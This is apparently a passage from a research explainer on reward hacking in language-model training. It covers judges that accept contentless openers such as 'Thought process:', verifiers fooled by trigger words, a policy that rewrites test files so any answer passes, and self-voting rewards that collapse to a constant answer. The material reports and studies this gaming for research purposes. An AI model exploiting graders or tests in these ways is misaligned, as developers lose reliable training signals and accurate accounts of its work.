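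In a comparison on a smaller dataset, borrowed responses raised the average RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 77%, and Mao and colleagues' own method of selecting pairs raised it to 82%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a 2026 conference paper, separates the factors in the reward model's internal representation that should determine reward from others, such as length or flattery, and computes the reward only from the first group.

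### Five measured shortcuts

Using borrowed responses works against shortcuts but doesn't identify them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) identified and measured five: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided.

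The team tested four reward models trained on the same public preference data and three general-purpose models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models did worse than chance, with choices that differed from people's more than half the time.

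A strong preference for a feature is not always a mistake. Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, the strongest preference the paper highlights, but the reward models disagreed with people on lists in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. On sycophancy, the judges stood out for choosing the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

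The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, a preference that seems too small to justify how strongly the reward models favor jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

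Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version is rejected. The average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall RewardBench performance held up.

Vagueness is the closest of the five features to prompt-independence, because a claim general enough to be safe will fit many questions. The vague responses in this study still addressed the question. The results therefore show that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that move toward prompt-independence, but not how far that effect would continue.

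### Deleting the question

The argument about shared prompts applies to reward models trained on preference pairs. Many reward models for mathematics learn instead from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Whether a solution is correct depends on the question, so one might expect these models to be much more sensitive to it.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the question. Deleting the question changed the scores only a little. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones often changed them most.

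The effect on picking solutions is easier to interpret. A small policy with 1 billion parameters averaged 24.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. The team had it write eight solutions to each problem and let a reward model choose one:

| What the reward model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question and the solution | 35.2% |
| The solution alone | 32.2% |
| The solution and a different question | 24.0% |

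The reward model still delivered about 70% of the improvement when it wasn't given the question, but none when it was given the wrong one. The differences were much smaller with a stronger policy, partly because choosing among its solutions gained only two or three points to begin with.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem. The result for mismatched questions shows that the question still makes some difference. Deleting the question probably has so little effect because a worked solution repeats much of it. If the solution begins by setting |2n − 7| equal to 3, the reward model hardly needs the problem statement. If so, a complete solution to some other problem would score badly, but a response without any details would contain nothing that conflicts with the question.

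### A judge that accepts "Thought process:"

The best-documented example comes from a training run by Zhao and colleagues in which the policy's answers shrank to stock opening phrases. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge had the reference answer, so its task looked easy. Response length dropped below 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01).

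After training, the policy answered 94.26% of about 5,000 new questions with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

Unlike most recorded cases, this one includes a count, so we can bound how much the responses depended on the questions. The published percentages imply that the responses' entropy, and therefore their mutual information with the questions, is at most about half a bit, far less than the roughly 12.3 bits needed to identify one question out of 5,000.

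*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Zhao and colleagues cite, had already shown that one fixed text could do well with a language model as judge. It tested "null models" that return the same output whatever the instruction, and these achieved high win rates on several benchmarks. Those researchers set out to cheat, whereas in the collapsed run the text emerged from ordinary training without anyone looking for it.

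Zhao and colleagues then tested ten contentless responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution", three of them in other languages. On five sets of questions, they measured each response's false-positive rate, which is how often a judge accepted it. For a fixed wrong answer, this rate is the same as its universality, the share of prompts on which the judge accepts it.

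| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME problems |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", grade-school arithmetic |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school arithmetic |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", high-school mathematics |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, high-school mathematics |
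| General-Verifier, a specialized judge | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME problems |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school arithmetic |

General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses almost every time, but it accepted one phrase on 87% of AIME problems. The highest acceptance rate matters more for training than the average, since a policy needs to find only one response that works.

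These judges date from 2024 and 2025. The GPT-4o and o1 tests used an API version from January 2025, and the Claude model is from May 2025, so the rates are not estimates for the judges of late 2026. The general weakness still appears in papers published in 2026, which report the AIME collapse and the self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld.

Blocking the known phrases would not help much. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their openers and found new ones that worked, including "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the arithmetic problems. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

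Retraining worked much better. The team took 160,000 examples of judged answers and added 20,000 in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared among the additions. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%, and it agreed with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did. But a judge that earlier researchers had trained on only the original 160,000 examples already had an average rate of 1.1% and a highest rate of 11.5%. Training on the original examples therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model, and the added sentences mainly reduced the remaining high rates. All of these figures come from fixed test phrases, which are easier to reject than the outputs of a policy that keeps searching for whatever the judge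 accepts.

### Why hiding the question helped

If the judges were simply ignoring the question, taking it away should make no difference. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two judges, which then saw only the response and the reference answer. False positives fell sharply:

| Questions | Qwen2.5 72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5 7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
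| High-school mathematics | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME problems | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

So the question contributed to the error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a capable judge solves the problem itself, compares its solution with the reference answer, and returns yes because the two match. The response then barely affects the verdict. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. The idea would also help explain why, within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32B and 72B judges accepted more empty responses than the 7B and 14B ones. It would also fit the 72B judge accepting more of them on easy arithmetic than on AIME problems, which it would often fail to solve.

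The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and it cannot be the full explanation. On open-ended reasoning, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses without seeing the question. Removing the question also shortens the instructions and makes it clearer that the task is to compare answers, which might help by itself. It is not a general remedy, because in open-ended subjects a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

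Mao and colleagues found a reward model whose preference depended on the responses and hardly on the prompt. If the hypothesis is right even for mathematics, this judge has nearly the opposite fault, since the question determines its verdict almost regardless of the response. Either fault can let a fixed output earn a high reward, but they need different tests. A developer can expose a large prompt-free reward by swapping the prompts under a pair of ordinary responses, but has to submit empty answers to find out whether a judge accepts them.

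## Why does training settle on the same answer for different prompts?

A reward can score a stock phrase too highly without the policy learning to use it, because the reference model may rarely produce the phrase and the KL penalty discourages large changes. How far the phrase spreads depends on the strength of that penalty and on whether the reward is graded or binary. It also depends on how an update made for one prompt changes the responses to others, which happens because one network is trained on many prompts.

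### The best policy for a given penalty

The training objective averages a separate term for each prompt, so one can find the best policy one prompt at a time. The first section described that policy without a proof. For a prompt x, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the rescaling factor, is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

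r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the reference model cancel out:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived this result for language models. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. The formula is older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

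The ratio of two responses' probabilities shows what happens as β falls, because Z(x) drops out:

log( π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) ) = log( π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) + ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )/β.

When β is small, the reward gap dominates. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

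As β goes to zero, the probability of the highest-reward response to a prompt approaches one, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others. If the same response has the highest reward on every prompt, its probability approaches one on all of them, and the mutual information between prompts and responses goes to zero. If that response is rare under the reference model, β has to be smaller before it dominates. It becomes more likely than another response once β drops below their reward gap divided by log k, where k is how many times likelier the other response was under the reference model.

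A policy that gives only one response is not, by itself, evidence of a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, even a perfect reward with one best response leads to a policy that gives only that response, though the response can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Two prompts and a stock phrase

To illustrate the takeover with numbers, suppose the questions about Peru and spiders are equally common. On each question, a poor reference model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, the other question's answer with probability 0.3 and "Great question!" with probability 0.1. The rewards are 1 for the right answer, 0 for the other question's answer and 1.5 for the phrase.

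At β = 1, the three weights are 0.6 · e = 1.63, 0.3 and 0.1 · e^1.5 = 0.45. They add up to 2.38, so the phrase's share is 0.45/2.38, or 0.19. The same calculation at smaller values of β gives the rest of the table.

| Policy | Right answer | Other question's answer | Phrase | Average reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.07 bits |
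| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.31 bits |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.45 | under 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.42 bits |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.04 bits |

At β = 0.25, the phrase already makes up more than half of the responses, and correct answers are less common than before training. Yet mutual information is about six times its starting value.

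This happens because the reward has two effects. It nearly eliminates the other question's answer, so "Lima" becomes much better evidence that the question was about Peru. It also makes the phrase more common, and the phrase is no evidence of which question was asked. In this example, mutual information is the share of responses that are not the phrase multiplied by the information those responses carry. That is 0.90 × 0.08 bits for the reference model and 0.45 × 0.93 bits at β = 0.25.

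The values between the rows show the delay more clearly. As β falls, right answers peak at 69% near β = 0.84. Mutual information keeps rising until β is about 0.37, where it reaches 0.49 bits, and by then right answers have dropped back to about 60%, where they started. The phrase overtakes the right answer at β = 0.5/log 6, or about 0.28. An engineer who waited for mutual information to fall would have missed the whole rise and fall in accuracy, although a count of the phrase would have grown throughout.

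The delay depends on the numbers. If the reference model had never mixed up the two questions, training would have no confusion to remove, and mutual information would fall from the start.

The rows can also represent stages of an idealized training run. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.05 · r) and rescales. After t steps, the policy is exactly the best policy for β = 20/t, so the three lower rows correspond to steps 20, 80 and 200. This assumes the reward stays fixed during training, but a reward based on the policy's own majority answer can change as the policy changes.

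### Why a yes-or-no reward behaves differently

A verifier gives every accepted response a reward of 1. The reward gap between two accepted responses in the ratio formula is therefore zero, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model for any β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β goes to zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with all rejected responses removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

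If a verifier accepts both the right answer and "Great question!" in the example above, the phrase makes up one seventh of accepted responses at every β. As β goes to zero, the policy gives the right answer 86% of the time and the phrase 14%, and mutual information rises to 0.86 bits out of a possible 1. The phrase took over in the table only because its reward was half a point higher than the right answer's.

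On this account, a policy inherits the verifier's mistakes without amplifying them, but those mistakes can still do damage. Suppose a question is so hard that the reference model answers it correctly once in a thousand attempts, but once in ten it gives a stock phrase that the verifier wrongly accepts. The phrase then makes up 99% of the accepted responses. A model trained mostly on such questions could end up giving the phrase in response to almost every prompt, even at the exact optimum.

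That explanation is less plausible when the model can already solve many of the problems. An ordinary model presumably produces a bare "Thought Process:" far less often than a correct solution, and filtering would keep it rare. Something in actual training must favour it, as happened in the run by Zhao and colleagues.

Dymetman offers one possible explanation. A real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect approximations. When β is small, the objective gives much more weight to the acceptance rate than to staying close to the reference model. His toy example has five possible responses, three of them acceptable. One policy closely resembles the filtered model, but the verifier rejects 7% of its responses. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single accepted response, and only 2% of its responses are rejected. The narrow policy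 scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.06.

This explains why a policy might narrow to a few accepted responses on one prompt, but not why it would settle on the same responses for different prompts.

### How an update on one prompt changes the others

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) look for the reason in the weights that all prompts share. When training makes the answer "17" more likely on one multiplication problem, the weight change usually makes "17" somewhat more likely on other problems too. If the verifier also accepts "17" on those problems, training on them increases its likelihood further. If the verifier rejects "17" there, training on them makes it less likely, including on the problem where the verifier accepts it.

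A formula, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work on training dynamics, adds up these pushes. For N prompts and very small steps along the exact gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) · Σ over x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K( (x, y), (x′, y′) ) ].

y′ is a response that the policy samples for prompt x′. K measures spillover, or how much a small update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. K is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The covariance is positive when the responses that do well on x′ are also the ones whose reinforcement makes y more likely on x.

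The term with x′ = x is the prompt's own update, and the remaining terms are the cross-prompt part. If every prompt has separate parameters, K is zero between prompts and the cross-prompt part disappears. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) gives a related derivation for GRPO, a standard RLVR method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting that average does not, in general, cancel the effects between prompts.

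A simplified case gives a useful rule. Take a wrong answer that the policy gives equally often on every prompt, and assume that the same answer on another prompt is the only source of spillover. Let u be its universality, as a share of prompts, and let V be the pass rate, the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is above average by 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is below average by V. The average push is

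u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V.

When the pass rate is 50%, training pushes down an answer that works on a quarter of the prompts and pushes up one that works on every prompt. As training raises the pass rate, other prompts push up an answer that works on three quarters of the prompts until the rate reaches 75%, then push it down. Only an answer that works on every prompt keeps getting a positive push until the verifier accepts everything.

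When the policy gives the wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others, a weighted share has to replace u. This share is the fraction of the policy's probability of giving that answer, weighted by the strength of the spillover, that falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it.

Li and colleagues compared this single channel with the exact cross-prompt effect in their model. The two had the same sign in 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual cases. The effects that the channel leaves out were about as large as the channel itself, so it can suggest a direction but not the final outcome.

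### Sixty-four multiplication problems

To test the effect, Li and colleagues built a task small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The prompts are the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the responses are the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". In the main experiment, the verifier always accepts the right answer and one wrong answer per prompt. The researchers varied only how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one (universality 1/64) to all 64 (universality 1). An ordinary error count is therefore the same in every condition.

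The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained it on a mixture of right answers and random strings, plus the accepted wrong answers, which got 3% of the training target. The resulting model was right 44.1% of the time. The main outcome is the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted response is wrong, averaged over prompts. It started at 0.128 and, if the filtering argument is right, should stay there.

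The main runs used 400 steps of the Adam optimizer and no KL penalty. When each wrong answer worked on a single prompt, the hack fraction ended at 0.025 and accuracy at 97.4%. When one wrong answer worked on all prompts, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

The fall from 0.128 to 0.025 is solid, but the rise to 0.160 is not. The ten runs with the universal wrong answer ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. Other training settings produced a much clearer rise:

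| Training method | Change in hack fraction, wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Change, wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, main runs | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, steps three times larger | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO, eight sampled responses per prompt | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| Adam, separate parameters for each prompt | +0.161 | +0.164 |

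The two Adam settings with shared parameters earned almost the same reward from the verifier on the universal wrong answer. Li and colleagues had selected the smallest step size whose reward came within 0.001 of the best, a choice a developer could make without knowing the true answers. The reward alone would not have revealed that tripling the step size leads to a much worse policy.

Plain gradient descent produced the clearest case when trained with the universal wrong answer, where the verifier accepts only one wrong string. The hack fraction reached 1.000 and accuracy fell to zero, so the policy must have been giving that string to almost every multiplication problem.

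With separate parameters, the hack fraction still rose, because each prompt has its own dynamics, but it rose by the same amount at every level of universality. That comparison also replaced the transformer with a table of probabilities, so the team ran another that kept the transformer. They gave each prompt its own copy, started all the copies from the same weights, and trained each on its own prompt. The hack fraction again did not depend on universality, and the copies kept an accuracy of 95.9% with the universal wrong answer. This is strong evidence that shared weights cause the effect in this model.

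Another experiment separated the verifier's errors from the policy's. In the main runs, the planted training had taught the policy to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts where the verifier would accept it. Li and colleagues therefore used the same starting model throughout, one that gave a shared wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, and varied only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. The effect was nearly all or nothing. Sharing suppressed the answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the prompts. The suppression disappeared only when the verifier accepted it on every prompt, and larger steps then amplified the answer strongly.

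The verifier's false-positive rate, meaning how many wrong answers it accepts, mattered less than universality. When the team varied both over an eightfold range, universality explained 43% of the variation in the odds of wrong answers against right ones, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

### What a repair or a KL penalty buys

Two verifiers with equally many errors can therefore need very different repairs. Li and colleagues planted two wrong answers on each prompt, one shared by all 64 prompts and one unique to the prompt. They then tried one patch that removed the shared answer and another that removed all the unique ones. Each patch eliminated 64 errors.

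Removing the shared answer left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% after removing the unique answers. With larger steps, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The verifier's own reward stayed at 97.3% or higher in all these runs, so it could not be used to tell which patch had worked.

The 8-point difference is weak evidence for the cross-prompt explanation, because even a policy with separate parameters showed a 6-point difference. That happened because the starting model gave the shared answer more often. The 38-point difference with larger steps is better evidence. If the effects of the starting model and shared weights add up, shared weights account for about 32 of those points, though with ten runs the plausible range is 16 to 48.

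In this setting, a KL penalty lowered accuracy because it pulls the policy toward the filtered model, which keeps the starting share of wrong answers. Training without a penalty had nearly eliminated wrong answers that worked on only one prompt. Raising β to 0.3 prevented this, so the hack fraction stayed at its starting value and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty therefore helps only when the starting mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

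These results all come from one tiny model with planted errors. A shared error here means an identical two-digit string, whereas a language model can make the same mistake in many different words. The direction of the effect also depends on the step size. With the two largest Adam settings, even wrong answers that worked on a single prompt became more common in all ten runs. Still, at every step size where training converged, wrong answers ended up more common when more prompts accepted them.

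### Certainly and python

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, had already shown in real language models that a verifier's error rate predicts little about how training will turn out. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and introduced errors into an otherwise exact verifier. They distinguish random errors, which affect any wrong answer with the same probability, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the response or the problem.

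A policy cannot learn to cause a random error. If a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers at random, right answers still earn 0.5 more on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, gives the general rule that random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. The signal gets weaker but keeps its direction. Egashira and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 new problems after training:

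| What the verifier wrongly accepts | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so the policies trained with "Certainly" still improved a lot, while those trained with "python" lost nearly all of their initial score.

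"Certainly" and "python" both have a universality of 1, since any wrong response containing either word passes on every problem, but the two rules led to different behavior. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policy put the word at the start and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Once nearly every response earned the full reward, the updates had little left to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. Under the "python" rule, the policy wrote Python-like code and invented the program's output.

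In the multiplication experiment, by contrast, the whole response is one number, so an accepted wrong answer always replaces the right one. The model can't repeat a phrase like "Certainly" and still adapt the rest of the response to the prompt.

Egashira and colleagues measured this compatibility with what they call conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing a given pattern are when graded against the true answers. In each of 51 training runs of OLMo3, they made the verifier accept any response that contained a particular three-word phrase. Phrases that were common at the start of training and came with worse-than-average answers tended to cause collapse. Common phrases that came with better-than-average answers caused accuracy to level off too early.

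Rewarding "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt's instructions, produced the clearest collapse. The phrase appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start. After training, the policy repeatedly copied the instructions instead of answering, and its true reward was 0.02. "Let me verify" also came with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. When training rewarded that phrase, the policy solved the problems without using it and reached a true reward of 0.89. Rewarding "to the result" made the policy write "add … to the result" at each addition, and its true reward reached 0.68.

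This fits the earlier point that a trigger's starting frequency matters. However, the verifier's initial error rate does not predict the damage. Narrowing the accepted range to one side of the right answer reduced the verifier's initial errors, yet OLMo3 ended up worse. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

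Collapse also depends on how reliably the trigger earns reward. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies stopped exploiting the word. The ratio formula predicts the direction of this effect, since a trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer earns 1.

The team also tried using the exact verifier for some of the training steps. Where accuracy had levelled off, using it for one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The repeated phrase was still a sign of a faulty verifier, but the answers were no longer bad.

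The rule that accepts nearly correct answers is just as systematic and reduced OLMo3's accuracy as much as "Certainly" did. But the numbers it accepts differ from problem to problem, so a search for prompt-independent outputs would probably not detect it.

### Could universality explain conflicting results?

Studies of larger models disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies a verifier's mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no amplification. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred newer ones. The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, but the share of these programs started at its long-run level and did not increase over 400 training steps. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, policies trained with the original tests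 ended within about 0.2 percentage points of those trained with the newer ones, even without a KL penalty.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic puzzles in which a model can rewrite the test file so that any answer passes. About 1.2% of the examples used to fine-tune one model contained cheating, and this was enough for later reinforcement learning to raise its cheating rate to 96%.

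Li and colleagues suggest that universality may account for the difference. A wrong program that passes three tests usually works on only one task, whereas a rewritten test file works on all of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, as no one has estimated universality for either study. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and earlier training. Zhang's result does not quite match the multiplication experiment either, because his wrong programs held steady instead of becoming rarer. Li and colleagues propose using Zhang's published responses to make the first estimate of universality.

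## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A developer with no answer key can let the policy produce its own labels by treating its most frequent answer to each prompt as correct. The policy can therefore alter this reward, whereas it could only exploit faults in the reward models and verifiers from the previous sections. Majority-vote reward often works well at first, but a policy can also earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every prompt, and several have learned to do so.

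### From votes to rewards

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models this way on mathematics problems. For each problem, a training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 32 responses, each with its final answer in a box.
2. A program reads the boxed answers. Responses without a readable answer don't vote.
3. The most common answer becomes the label for that problem.
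4. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
5. The update makes responses more likely if they earned more than the others.

The vote is useful because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a policy solves a problem 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. The right answer then wins a vote among 32 responses well over 90% of the time, and training reinforces it. But if half of the responses share one wrong answer, that answer usually wins and training reinforces it instead.

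The average reward on a problem is the share of responses that give the most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the responses agree, whether or not they are correct. A policy that always solves the problem is therefore optimal under this reward, but so is a policy that answers "1" to every problem.

That doesn't explain why training would end there rather than at the correct answers, which earn just as much reward. If each problem had its own parameters, training would tend to settle on whichever answer was already most common for that problem, and those answers differ between problems. A constant answer therefore requires the spillover between prompts described in the previous section. In the multiplication experiment, the researchers fixed the universality of each wrong answer in advance. Under a majority vote, universality can grow during training, because "1" earns reward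 on each additional problem where it becomes the most common answer.

The simplified rule from that experiment also suggests that hard problems are riskier. Under the rule, training on other prompts makes an answer more likely when the share of prompts where it is rewarded exceeds the average reward. On hard problems the votes are split among many answers, so the average reward is low and a shared answer can be rewarded on fewer prompts and still become more likely. Nobody has tested the rule on majority votes, but Shafayat and colleagues found that harder problems led to earlier collapse.

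### Early gains, then the answer 1

Their main runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, with 16 problems per step and a weak KL penalty. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems not in the training data.

On two of the training sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 919 older AIME problems, training on the majority vote did about as well as training on true labels. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder competition problems. Accuracy on it rose about as fast as with true labels at first, but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true labels eventually reached. On all three training sets, peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

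After the peak on DAPO, accuracy collapsed. The vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at about the same time, while the run with true labels kept improving. The team saw a similar collapse on MATH when they trained for more than two passes through the data, and on DAPO with a different 14-billion-parameter model.

By step 1,200, the policy answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. For example, it answered a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. The paper prints only three examples, but the accuracy curves show that the damage was widespread.

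The tokens around the boxed answer look almost random, so repeated responses to one problem differ a lot but contain nothing about the problem. Checking for falling entropy or identical responses would therefore miss this collapse, but counting how often each boxed answer appears would reveal it immediately.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same reward led to a different optimum. The policy's responses to nearly every problem again converged on a single answer, but accuracy stayed high, so the answers must still have differed between problems. They conjecture that the small number of problems explains the difference. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and provide no further training signal. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem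 is an easy way to make them agree.

### Correct working, wrong answer

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on 1,024 science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote over 16 responses. Accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps, but they report that the reasoning stayed intact.

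The paper includes two responses from step 846. In the first, the policy has to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. It correctly calculates 68.4 grams but then gives 0 as its final answer. In the second, it has to find the top speed of a wheel under friction. It derives the right formula and again answers 0.

Both responses earned the full reward because all the sampled responses to those problems agreed on 0. Rahman and colleagues say the policy answered 0 whatever the problem, but they give no count. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding*, they print a response that simplifies a nested fraction to 109/33, adds 109 and 33 to get 142, and concludes that the value is 0.

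The reward depends only on the boxed answer, so it gives the policy no direct reason to keep the reasoning or to abandon it. Neither outcome is surprising, and none of these papers explains why the reasoning survived in some runs and not in others. The two cases look very different to an observer:

| | Shafayat and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | Incoherent tokens | Sensible working on the problem |
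| Final answer | 1 | 0 |
| Information about the problem in the whole response | Almost none | High |
| Information about the problem in the final answer | Almost none | Almost none |

Mutual information computed over whole responses would not flag the sucrose response, since it could hardly belong to any other problem. The final answer needs to be measured separately. But measuring only final answers would miss cases where the answer is still specific to the problem after the reasoning has stopped being so.

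Results from Zhang and colleagues support the separation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with three rewards that need no labels: majority vote, self-certainty (confidence in each next token), and low entropy. They tested each policy before and after it collapsed, using benchmarks that included CRUX, which tests reasoning about code, and MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects.

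| Reward | MATH-500, before and after | CRUX, before and after | MMLU-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4%, 2.8% | 53.0%, 52.8% | 51.1%, 50.2% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4%, 2.8% | 50.1%, 8.1% | 48.8%, 29.7% |
| Low entropy | 76.6%, 2.8% | 50.8%, 31.8% | 50.2%, 28.1% |

All three policies failed at mathematics. The policy trained with majority voting was still nearly as good as before on tasks that don't ask for a boxed answer, so general benchmarks would have shown almost no damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this policy had learned to put a fixed wrong answer in the box and that its reasoning had changed little. The policies trained with the other two rewards learned to repeat themselves, and they did so on other tasks too.

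### What kept training stable

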